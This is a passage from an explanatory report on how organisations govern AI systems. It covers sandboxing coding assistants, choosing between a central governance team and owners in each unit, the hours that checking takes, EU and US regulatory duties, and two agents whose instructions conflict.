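When GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced AI coding assistants, it first restricted them to its own employees and to less critical systems. IMDA reports that GovTech then let users run the assistants in sandboxes, closed environments where a mistake can't spread, so users no longer had to approve every command. The shop could also remove unnecessary checks by giving each new one an expiry date. After three months, the owner would have to show what the check had caught, replace it with a limit in the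 software, or drop it.

### A central team or an owner in each unit

Promise Akwaowo, who works on AI governance at Royal Mail Group, argues for a centre of excellence that brings together technical, operational and risk expertise. The centre would guide the design and testing of each system, release it in stages, and set clear escalation routes. Akwaowo argues from experience and offers no data, but a central team can see every system, apply one standard, and notice when two departments have bought the same faulty product.

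A central governance team's main weakness is that it lacks what Jensen and Meckling call specific knowledge. For example, a central reviewer may not know that one depot has been holding parcels. The team can also become a bottleneck. If business units propose five new uses of AI a week and the team can assess three, 104 will be unassessed after a year. EY's findings on missed deadlines and bypassed governance suggest that some of them may already be running without approval.

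Owners in each unit know the work and can act at once, but they also rate the risk of systems they want to use. Large companies tend to divide the job. IMDA describes how PwC Singapore does this for an AI tool for drafting reports. The tool's owner is responsible for its appropriate use, a technology risk team advises on controls, the team that built the tool monitors it, and specialists review each draft. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, sorts agents into five levels of independence. The lowest levels go through a light process, and only the highest need an architecture review. If three of the five weekly proposals went through a similar light process, the overstretched central team would have two to assess and could keep up.

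A small firm can copy this division without creating a team. One person, perhaps the operations manager, keeps the list, sets the limits that apply to everyone and can stop any system. Each unit owns its systems and audits them itself, because its clerks can recognise a correct decision. Somebody outside the unit should pick the sample, which takes a few minutes and prevents the unit from choosing easy cases. Coordination is also easier in a small firm, where the same person may handle both governance and security. In IBM's study, only 19% of organisations reported that their governance and security teams worked together.

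### When a firm outgrows informal oversight

The hours spent on checking are the simplest sign that oversight has become a full-time job. Fifty checks a day at three minutes each take two and a half hours, so three agents as busy as the refund agent would need seven and a half hours of checking a day. The firm is then already paying for a full-time overseer's hours, but they are spread among people whose managers judge them on other work.

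A single system can justify dedicated staff if the stakes are high enough. A firm that uses AI to reject job applicants or price life insurance in Europe will face the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, a delayed date that the EU has formally adopted. It will need someone with the training and authority to carry out those duties, even if it uses no other AI.

Regulated firms may reach this point sooner, because an outsider can ask them for proof. OCC (2026), a framework from the US national bank regulator, sets out how examiners should evaluate banks' use of AI in lending, payments, fraud detection and customer service. It covers risk tiers, human approval, performance monitoring, internal audit and "independent challenge", which in banking means criticism from people who neither built the system nor depend on it. Informal oversight cannot easily provide such criticism,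 because the person who knows a system best is usually its owner.

Informal oversight also fails when systems with different owners start to affect each other. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a second agent that protects revenue by blocking refunds above a threshold. Each may be following its instructions correctly, and auditors who checked either one alone would find nothing wrong, but the customer is promised a refund and then refused it. The firm needs someone with authority over both agents to decide which should take priority.
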